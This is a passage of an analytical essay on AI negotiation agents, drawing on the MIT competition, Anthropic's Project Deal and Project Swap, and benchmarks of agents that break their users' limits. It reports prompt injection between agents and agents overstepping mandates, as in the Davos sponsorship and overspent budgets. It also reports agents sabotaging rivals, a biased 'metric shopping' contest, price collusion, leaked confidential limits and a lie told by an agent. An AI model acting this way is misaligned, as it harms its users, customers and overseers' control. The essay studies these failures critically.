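When an agent reveals confidential information just because the counterpart asked, it seems right that its principal should bear the loss, as a company does when its sales representative blurts out the lowest price. An agent that asks for the other side's best price and gets a truthful answer has done nothing wrong. The injected message is different because it misrepresents what it is. Designers can test a message by asking whether it would still be honest if the other agent's principal were reading it, which permits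 blunt questions but not text disguised as an instruction.

The deployer of the vulnerable agent also has a duty to test whether it would resist such a request before letting it bargain for users, because most users can't check this themselves. Walsh notes that people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate, whereas models are designed to follow instructions.

### When hard bargaining does pay

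The competition offers principals a self-interested reason to want cooperative agents. This argument is attractive because nobody has to persuade a company to be generous, but how widely it applies depends on how the organisers set up the contest.

The overall ranking also rewarded the counterpart's satisfaction, which made cooperation look somewhat better than it would to a company that cared only about profit. Warm agents also earned more for themselves, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. But those earnings depended on how bad it was to end without a deal. An agent got about 2,140 points from a typical completed employment contract and 500 from no deal. If no deal had been worth 1,800 points and the agents had behaved the same way, the points warm agents gained by reaching more deals would have only about matched the points they gave up within their deals.

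The agents in the MIT competition also could not punish a betrayal in a later round; they could only walk away. Vaccaro compares the result to Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies succeed, but Axelrod's programs played each other repeatedly and could retaliate. Warmth might be more valuable in repeated dealings, since a company that bargains with the same supplier every year has a reputation to protect. The researchers list this as a question for future work.

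An agent's score also depended on the other entrants, because it was an average across this particular field, which included one agent whose entire prompt told it to be the worst negotiator possible. All the agents used a small model from 2024, much less capable than the GPT-5 agent that Zhu and colleagues found could match or beat trained business students. A more capable agent might judge better how far it can push before the other side leaves, which is one reason to look at Anthropic's later comparison of ruthless and cooperative Claude agents. Hard bargaining has already worked for the Bayesian agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which took the most surplus despite frequent rejections. A rejected proposal doesn't have to end the talks, so an agent may lose little by asking for too much and trying again.

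Curhan himself points out the most serious limit. He told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the imbalance of power is extreme, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Claiming leaves the client worse off once more than one in seven contractors walk away, but a contractor who depends on the client won't walk away, so the client can safely take its 70 points. An agent that cooperated only out of self-interest would therefore be considerate to a supplier with plenty of other customers and harsh to one that depended on Walmart, even though the dependent supplier needs more protection.

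Some duties hold even when breaking them is profitable. An agent shouldn't lie about the goods, inject instructions into its counterpart, or talk someone into a deal it has good reason to think is worse for them than no deal. Therapist 2.0's sale at $126 seems to break the last of these duties, however pleasant the conversation was, because the agent knew about the $120 chair.

A seller who asks for a large share by holding out for $110 for the chair still leaves the buyer with a gain of $10. If both can easily go elsewhere, this does not seem to wrong anyone. The client's pretence of caring about the payment date is more objectionable because it is wasteful. Compared with the open trade, the client gains 10 points and the contractor loses 30.

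Even a selfish client could do better than a deal that gives it 70 points and the contractor 30. Once it knows what the contractor wants, it can agree to the full trade of early delivery for payment up front, then ask for a discount worth 15 points. The client ends up with 75 and the contractor with 45, so both are better off. A designer could therefore require an agent to look for trades that benefit both sides before haggling over money, and a profit-minded principal would have little reason to object.

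The principal might object to giving up the discount. If the contractor grants the discount only because it has no other customers, and several competing clients would have paid the full price, the discount is unfair by Wertheimer's test, and the client has to forgo 15 points it could safely have taken.

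## Anthropic's two marketplaces and the agent's duty to its user

Unlike the MIT competition's simulated negotiations over a chair and a job, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real belongings. Claude agents traded them on behalf of their owners, who could say afterwards what they thought of the results. A second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books, and compared agents that looked out only for their owner with agents that also considered everybody else. In both experiments, Anthropic studied its own models and staff. The participants knew these systems well, worked together and had little to lose, so the experiments are better evidence of what can happen between agents than of how often it would happen among the public.

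### Four copies of one market

For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. At the end, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

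The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary English on Slack, the company's chat system. They closed deals without asking their owners, who could not intervene. One man ended up with a snowboard exactly like the one he already had. In a conversation about spending a day with a colleague's dog, an agent falsely said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house. The lie was harmless, but an agent that invents an excuse could also invent a fact about the goods. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents in this hands-off way in the real world.

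The company ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed or which market was real. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

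### What a stronger model was worth

Since the same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, Anthropic could estimate the effect of the model itself. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | .057 |
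| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | .378 |

If the two price effects add up, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to a buyer with Haiku than when Haiku sells it to a buyer with Opus. The median item sold for $12, so this is a large difference. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus's advantage as a seller was $3.64.

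Some individual gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, compared with $35 for Haiku. Opus had asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Much of the advantage in that sale seems to have come from a higher opening price and rival bidders, who give a seller a better alternative if a deal falls through.

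Anthropic cautions that agents chose whom to deal with, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. That would still be an advantage for Opus's owner. A bigger reason for caution is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding, since it charges more for its larger models. However, it notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *PieArena*, reached similar conclusions about model size.

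The price gains and the extra deals differ ethically. In the bike sale, the $27 the seller lost by using Haiku stayed with the buyer. If everyone upgraded to Opus, gains like this would largely cancel out, and everyone would pay for the more expensive model. An extra deal can create new surplus, because one person gets a bike and another clears out a garage, so upgrading everyone might still be worthwhile unless Opus agents had simply taken the extra deals from Haiku agents.

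### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06, so both ratings were favourable. However, the average could also be near 4 if participants thought some deals were unfair to the buyer and an equal number were unfair to the seller.

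Survey participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had produced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. With so few people, the result is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong one for Opus. It is still worrying because these participants saw all four outcomes side by side, while an ordinary user would see only one and have even less chance of noticing a disadvantage.

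The ratings may also have been right. Someone who would pay $20 for a lamp has no reason to call a price of $14 unfair, even if a better agent would have bought it for $11. Any complaint would be that losses of $3 add up over many purchases, although no single deal looks bad.

In Project Deal, chance decided who got the weaker agent, but in a real market it would often be income. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that OpenAI reserves its "dots", personal agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, for subscribers to two of its paid plans, and that Meta charges people who exceed the free limit on its Muse model. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. She also warned that agents could widen existing gaps in bargaining power if the best ones go mainly to the rich.

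Both could happen at once. A tenant who used to accept whatever rent the landlord named might do better with a cheap agent than with none, but still lose more if the landlord has an expensive one. So it matters whether the landlord already bargained well without software.

Changing how agents trade could also narrow the gap. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, warn that markets of agents could worsen inequality and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In a very simple version, the buyer's and seller's agents would each privately submit a limit, and the price would be halfway between the two. With limits of $80 and $50 for a bicycle, the price is $65, whichever models the two sides can afford. The agents no longer haggle, but they can still gain by misstating their limits. If the buyer's agent claims a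 limit of $70, the price falls to $60, but if both sides misstate their limits by too much, they lose the deal.

### Instructions mattered less than expected

Owners in Project Deal could tell their agents how to behave. One wanted to seem nice to his coworkers and to "facilitate trade", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the aggressive instructions, then compared the results of agents with and without them.

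Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers allowed for that, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be due to chance, and aggression had no clear effect on whether an item sold.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One owner asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent pretended to wipe away tears as it haggled over the folding bike. But people chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways from those who wanted a kind one. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform. A fairer test would assign the instructions to the agents,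 as the company did in its second market.

### Trading books

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, each of 201 employees from six offices brought in a book to give away. They each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book and look for a swap. The aim was for everybody to take home a book they would enjoy.

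To find out how well the agents understood their owners, Anthropic asked each person to rank ten books and compared this with the agent's ranking. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent agreed with its owner about which book was better in 61 per cent of them. That is about 27 pairs, when tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 right. The company calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is also much closer to guessing than to knowing what somebody wants. (NDTV Profit describes the participants as giving ranked lists to their agents, but according to Anthropic's summary the rankings served to score the agents.)

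Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Economists such as Shahidi and Rusak expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want. Anthropic's interview took five minutes, and the market worked less well because of what it missed.

Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to make sure that everybody left with a book. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the research, reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus raised the score by 0.12. Clubic adds that cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

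However, the score was based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the owner's. Suppose a cooperative agent gives up one book and takes another that it ranks lower. If the 61 per cent figure applied to such pairs, the owner would be worse off in 61 of 100 swaps and better off in 39. The agent was probably right more often about books far apart in its ranking, so this exaggerates the uncertainty. Even so, the owners may have lost less from cooperation than the 0.02 suggests, and gained less from the stronger model than the 0.12 suggests.

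In the MIT competition, warm agents earned more for themselves, whereas here the cooperative ones earned slightly less. These results are compatible, because a warm agent could still try to get as much as possible for itself, as Therapist 2.0 did. Anthropic's cooperative agents had to care about how other people fared, which sometimes meant giving up a book.

### What an agent owes its user and what it owes others

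The traditional case for undivided loyalty comes from legal advocacy. Henry Brougham, defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, said that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client. On this view, a negotiation agent owes its principal the best lawful deal it can get. The counterpart has an agent too, or can get one, while the principal may have nobody else on their side. The principal also can't watch the talks, so it would be hard for them to trust an agent that might give something away to the counterpart.

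The opposing view is that an agent representing one person still has duties to the other. Alvin Rubin, an American federal judge, argued in "A Causerie on Lawyers' Ethics in Negotiation" (1975) that a lawyer should not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other side. In court, a judge can reject an advocate's bad argument, but in a marketplace only the two agents can stop a one-sided deal. Project Deal suggests that one of them will often be the weaker bargainer.

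An invented book swap can test both views. Anna wants Ben's novel most, but would be nearly as happy with Chloe's travel book. Ben would be equally happy with Anna's book or Dan's. Chloe wants only Anna's book, and Dan wants only Ben's. The numbers show how much each person gains, and zero means keeping their own book.

| | Anna swaps with Ben | Anna swaps with Chloe, Ben with Dan |
|---|---|---|
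| Anna | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dan | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.7 | 3.0 |

A purely loyal agent gets Anna the novel, while a cooperative one gets her the travel book, which leaves her 0.1 worse off and Chloe and Dan each 0.7 better off.

Fairness to the counterpart doesn't settle the matter, though, because Ben is the counterpart in the first swap and does equally well in both. Two other people on the trading floor lose. Anthropic's cooperative instruction therefore required more than fair dealing between two parties. It would be too demanding as a general duty, since a person's agent shouldn't turn down a flat because another family needs it more, unless the person has agreed to that.

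In this case, Anna may well have agreed. She joined an event meant to get everybody a book, and she might be embarrassed to learn that her agent had left two colleagues without one for a gain of 0.1. An agent that took the travel book would then be doing what she wanted. The owner who asked his agent to be nice to his coworkers had a similar aim. An agent loyal to people like these has to show others some generosity, even when being ruthless would get its user a better book.

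The two views conflict more sharply when the counterpart's agent makes a mistake. Suppose Ben's novel is a signed first edition worth $300, and his agent, not realising this, offers it for Anna's paperback. A strict advocate for Anna would accept at once. But Anna's agent has good reason to think that Ben would rather keep his book, so the swap would leave him worse off than no deal. It should therefore mention the signature before accepting. Anna loses a windfall, but she had no claim to a gain that depended on a mistake by Ben's agent.

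If Ben knows what the book is worth and bargains badly over a few dollars, Anna's agent has no similar duty to help him. Ben still gains, and he can refuse. Anna might choose to be generous, but her agent shouldn't give away her money without asking her. This matters most when the principal is the weaker party. A job candidate's agent shouldn't accept a lower salary to be fair to a large employer, because fairness should protect the candidate.

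The Project Swap results suggest that users may lose little when their agents show restraint, since ruthless bargaining raised the book score by only 0.02. But that score can't be converted into money, and colleagues swapping books can find many trades that suit everyone. In a salary negotiation, much of what the candidate gives up goes to the employer. The book trades alone therefore shouldn't determine how an agent bargains by default.

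The larger effect, 0.12, concerns competence, which an agent also needs to be loyal to its user. According to Realtid, the Project Swap report compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. That duty mostly requires diligence. An agent that misreads its owner's taste serves them badly, however hard it bargains for the book.

### Users who ask for incompatible things

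Agents that take loyalty to their users literally can become destructive. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

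Newer models were often better at making peace, and 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents conceded politely and gave up on what their users had asked for.

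This is a better outcome than sabotage, but two of the three agents traded away their users' instructions without authorisation, in a contest that a rival had biased. In other successful truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the decision with the people who had given the conflicting orders.

### When outsiders pay

All four people in the book swap at least took part in the market. A deal can also suit everyone involved because the harm falls on people outside it.

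The same August 2026 report describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods they had bought at identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to roughly what the sellers paid. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, one of them said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

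Suppose that four sellers pay $10 for each item. Sixty customers would pay up to $14, and another forty would pay up to $12.

| Gain | Price of $10 | Agreed price of $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four sellers | $0 | $60 |
| The 60 customers, together | $240 | $0 |
| The 40 customers, together | $80 | $0 |
| Everyone | $320 | $240 |

Among the sellers, the agreement passes every test of mutual benefit from the first section. Each does better than with no deal, no other price would earn them more in total, and they share the profit equally, as Nash's rule requires. Yet they gain $240 by making customers $320 worse off. The $80 difference is the value of the forty sales that no longer happen. Those forty people are free to refuse the higher price, but they still lose the benefit of buying at the lower one.

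Neither view of the agent's duty handles this well. An agent that serves only its principal should join the agreement, and one that must also be fair to its counterparts has no reason to object, since its counterparts here are the rival sellers. Restricting agents to lawful deals helps, because American and European competition law forbids sellers to agree on prices. But a seller may generally match a rival's published price if they have no agreement.

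Anthropic found that after it removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. The company calls this collusion, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers in textbook Bertrand competition also end up with identical prices, at cost. The harm depends on how far above cost the matched prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion. Both results come from simulated markets with only Anthropic's own models, and the company expects agents in real markets to act less alike.

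That similarity could be part of the cause. Anthropic observes that copies of a model often make the same choice in the same situation, so competition between them can disappear. Making the same choice doesn't always favour the sellers, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which hurt them all.

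According to Clubic, several companies have the same worry, and in July the French competition authority passed on their fears that agents negotiating prices with one another might collude. The authority also called for open standards, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules of such markets. A customer who pays $14 took no part in the sellers' talks and may never hear of them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by deals among many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. He expects a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms.

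### Lawyers, licences and signed mandates

*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (Financial Times, 18 October 2026) reported that Anthropic had consulted law firms about negotiating norms. The company wanted to learn how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. Its questions included how firmly agents should press, when they should check with their users, and how far they should trust other agents without becoming paranoid. The report relied on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

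Anthropic had already tested how easily false reports mislead its models. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the liar by comparing reports. When the scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the cheaper Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. People with weaker agents may therefore lose money both when their agents haggle badly and when they act on false reports.

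Lawyers are an imperfect model for agents because lawyers' conduct doesn't depend on good norms alone. A lawyer who lies about a material fact risks being disciplined and will probably face the same opponents again. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to.

Certification could supply some of what is missing. Realtid reports that Project Swap's researchers suggest agents may need something like the licensing exams that brokers and advisers have to pass, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The 61 per cent agreement on books is an example of what such a test could measure. The pass mark would have to depend on the stakes, since a score good enough for a free book would be too low for a house sale. Someone other than the developer should also mark the test. In both of its marketplaces, Anthropic supplied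 the agents, recruited the participants from its own staff and assessed the results, partly using Claude's own rankings in Project Swap.

The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had explored having users sign a digital document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the mandate in the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has barred representatives from acting outside the powers a client has granted. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so those rules don't automatically apply to it. But a signed mandate would let the other side check that an agent has the authority to make a deal. It could also help establish who is responsible when a deal goes wrong. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that it is unclear whether this should be the deployer, the developer or the person who wrote the instructions.

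The document would need a public part and a private part. If a buyer's mandate showed the seller that the agent could spend up to $80, the price would quickly become $80. The private part could hold this limit and any wish to be generous, such as Anna's willingness to take her second choice so that others get a book.

A signature would not have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, because the owner might have signed a mandate to buy it without thinking to mention that he already had the same one. A mandate also cannot protect people outside the deal. For example, the four sellers could each sign a document telling their agents never to sell below $14.

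## Buying agents and the user's right to refuse

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agent searched overnight for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. It got Heyneman a speaking slot, but it also agreed, against his instructions, that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

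He couldn't afford it. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Andrew Lee, whose company built the software, says that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. Neither report gives the wording of Heyneman's instructions. But a request for a speaking slot doesn't really conflict with a spending limit. Together they mean that the agent should turn down the slot if it costs more than that limit.

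### Four powers of refusal

People who let an agent bargain for them can keep the power to set limits beforehand, to approve a deal before it binds them, to stop the talks, and to cancel afterwards. Heyneman relied on limits set beforehand, but they failed.

Limits take none of the user's time during the talks, but the user has to foresee what will matter. For example, someone who asks for a speech may not think to rule out a sponsorship. A model also may not follow a limit written in its instructions, whereas a payment system can block anything above $500 whatever the model does. Even a payment block wouldn't have helped in Davos, because the agent made a promise in a conversation and paid nothing.

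Lee suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. Under that rule, Heyneman could have reviewed the promise before it was sent and avoided the bill, but the agent couldn't have negotiated while he slept. A looser rule would require approval only for messages that commit the user to something, but the software would then need a reliable way to recognise a commitment.

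Declining an offer does not necessarily end the talks. A buyer who turns down $90 may soon hear from the agent about $88 and then $85, and each exchange gives the seller another chance to learn how keen the buyer is. To end the talks, the buyer needs to know that they are still going on and needs a command that stops them.

Someone who was asleep while their agent negotiated can only cancel afterwards, and their ability to do so depends heavily on the other side. Some consumers have a legal right to cancel. According to CBS News, American Express has also announced that it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by the errors of certain AI agents. That protection applies to card charges, so it would presumably not cover a promise to sponsor a conference.

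Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal could only give instructions beforehand, because their agents closed deals without asking them. Users in this position can refuse a deal only if the agent stays within the limits they set.

### Agents with a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having language models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. They collected real retail prices for 100 products and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale cost of each. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer was told to get the lowest possible price and reject anything over budget. The seller was told to earn as much as possible and never sell below cost.

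For the main comparison, the researchers used 50 of the products and gave the buyer five budgets for each. The table shows what these budgets would be for a car that costs the seller $24,000 and retails at $30,000.

| Budget | Amount | Deals within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above retail | $36,000 | Any price from $24,000 to $36,000 |
| Retail price | $30,000 | Any price from $24,000 to $30,000 |
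| Midway between retail and wholesale | $27,000 | Any price from $24,000 to $27,000 |
| Wholesale cost | $24,000 | Only $24,000 |
| 20% below wholesale | $19,200 | None |

Nine models played both buyer and seller against one another and against copies of themselves, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation. With the lowest budget, the buyer's agent can serve its user only by giving up on the purchase.

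OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the worst. To see what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared the deals that DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, made with a copy of itself and with three weaker models. The weaker models paid about 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers than the copy did, and received 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers. These figures are averages over the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The products included houses, so the average price was about $1.4 million, and 2 per cent of that is nearly $30,000.

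Some agents also broke their limits:

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Skill at bargaining didn't guarantee obedience. The o3 model exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini did.

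The averages also obscure the greater risk to users with tight budgets. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three tighter budgets. If the overall rates weight the five budgets equally, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in nearly 20 per cent of negotiations with a tight budget. An agent is therefore more likely to exceed the limit of a user with little money, who is also less able to absorb the loss.

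When users had generous budgets, several of the models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller then asked for a price near that figure. Even when they didn't pay above retail, agents with more to spend bargained less. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest.

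A buyer who can afford $36,000 for a car but can get the same one elsewhere for $30,000 has a reservation value of $30,000. An agent that knows only the buyer's account balance could pay $34,000 and stay within its mandate, yet leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than if it had refused the deal and the buyer had bought elsewhere. Users should therefore base their agents' limits on their alternatives, not their bank balance.

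Some agents also had trouble leaving a negotiation, and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common among weak buyers with low budgets. It wasted time but didn't cost the user money. Still, an agent that can't recognise a hopeless negotiation does a poor job of protecting the user's power to stop.

### Newer agents and changing limits

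These nine models are dated, ranging from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. Later tests with newer models and more realistic mandates still find agents that break their limits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where one seller's agent deals with several buyers at once, some open-source models broke the economic limit on acceptable deals up to 38.3 per cent of the time.

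Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models on tasks such as disputing a bill, recovering a deposit or selling a bicycle. The agent's mandate has two thresholds. For example, a user selling a bicycle might let the agent accept $70 or more by itself, require it to ask before accepting anything between $50 and $70, and rule out anything less. In 30 per cent of the situations, the simulated user tightens the lower limit during the talks, as a seller might after hearing from a dealer who would pay $60. An agent that then settles for $55 has followed an instruction that no longer applies. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent has to walk away.

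Asking for the required approval took the agent only one turn, but agents still made a deal or shared a protected document without it in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Across all models, 48 per cent of deals involved some breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Many of these breaches were probably leaks, since some models revealed the user's limit far more often than they exceeded their authority. Leaks were expensive here because Liu had programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the user's limit once it knew it, which is harsher than how current models usually behave.

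The test left out the best proprietary models and switched off extended reasoning where it could, so the best models, or models using extended reasoning, might do better. Liu tried two obvious fixes on one model, better instructions and a check in the program's code. Neither greatly increased the share of negotiations that ended correctly without a breach. The check can block unauthorised deals, but it can't stop an agent from revealing confidential information.

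*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the frontier model GPT-5.5, in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Agents also confirmed purchases before the goods were due to arrive, or before an inspection. Confirming a purchase usually removes the buyer's easiest chance to refuse a faulty item, so an agent can also give away the user's power to cancel.

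### Which side's model says no

When the user is away, the agent has to refuse requests on the user's behalf. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (October 2026) studied how much whether an agent refuses depends on the model that receives the request and how much on the model that makes it. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, but it could donate or invest if that seemed reasonable. The other had up to ten turns to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception. Fifteen agents played 1,049 of these games, and each played every other in both roles.

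The holder's model accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's model for 2 per cent. The average transfer varied by up to $84 depending on the holder and $25 depending on the requester. Without the most extreme agents, the shares of variation were 22 per cent and 4 per cent. Rewriting the appeal made no meaningful difference. Requesters raised an average of $19.80 when they pleaded for one person and $22 when they pleaded for a group.

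Most holders either kept everything or gave in early. Those that more often refused the opening request tended to lose less overall. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4 per cent of games, compared with 95 per cent for those whose first gift was above $50.

Training can unintentionally weaken this resistance. Sadab and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave away 12 per cent of its money in its standard version and 84 per cent after they had trained it to persuade. A company could cause the same problem by building a sales assistant and then using the same model to handle purchases. Ordinary safety tests might not catch it, because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation is not harmful. The evidence comes from a single before-and-after comparison, but the researchers also trained another small model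 on examples of refusal, and its losses fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent.

In the experiment with budgets, the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did, even though the buyers held the money. The two results are consistent if the model matters most on the side that has to refuse requests, since those buyers asked for discounts and the sellers had to refuse them. A user's agent may therefore be most vulnerable when somebody asks it for something, such as a deposit, an upgrade or a sponsorship.

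Refusing everything is a good strategy only in a game like the $100 one, where the holder gets nothing in return. A buyer's agent that never accepts a deal is useless. It has to tell good deals from bad ones, and sometimes only the user knows which are which.

### When an agent should ask

Preference elicitation means finding out what a user wants by asking questions. In "Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation" (2015), Tim Baarslag and Enrico Gerding treat each question as a burden on the user, because people tire of answering. Their agent decides at each stage of the negotiation whether another answer is worth that burden, instead of asking everything at the start.

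Suppose an agent has found a holiday flat on the fourth floor with no lift. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the deal would gain the user 20 and a 30 per cent chance that it would lose the user 40, depending on whether they mind the stairs. Accepting without asking is worth

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2.

If the agent asks first, the user accepts the flat when it suits them and declines when it doesn't. With a cost of 3 for the interruption, asking is worth

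0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 − 3 = 11.

Asking the user incurs a loss of 3 but avoids an expected loss of 12. If the agent is 98 per cent sure that the flat suits the user, the expected loss from not asking is only 0.8, so asking isn't worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile if the flat almost certainly doesn't suit them.

| Chance that the flat suits the user | Accept unasked | Ask | Decline unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
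| 10% | −34 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 98% | 18.8 | 16.6 | 0 |

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever the chance is between 15 and 92.5 per cent. The range depends on the stakes. If a bad flat would lose the user 400 instead of 40, the agent should ask even at 98 per cent, because the expected loss is then 2 per cent of 400, or 8.

Whether to ask also depends on the agent's alternatives. If it already has another flat that is certain to gain the user 16, asking about the stairs has an expected gain of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 16 − 3 = 15.8, so it should take the other flat without asking. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this search problem in 1979.

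A weakness of the rule is that it relies on the agent's own estimate of how well it understands the user. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 98 per cent won't ask, so the users it understands worst may hear from it least. Developers would need to compare an agent's confidence with what users say when it does ask.

The rule also treats the user's answer only as information, when it is also what gives the agent permission. Even if Heyneman's agent had been 98 per cent sure that the sponsorship would pay for itself, it would have had no right to buy it, because he had told it not to. The calculation should therefore apply only to deals that the mandate allows the agent to accept. Liu's two thresholds are one way to do this. The agent can't go below the user's minimum and must ask about offers in the middle range, however sure it is.

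### Whether approval is a real choice

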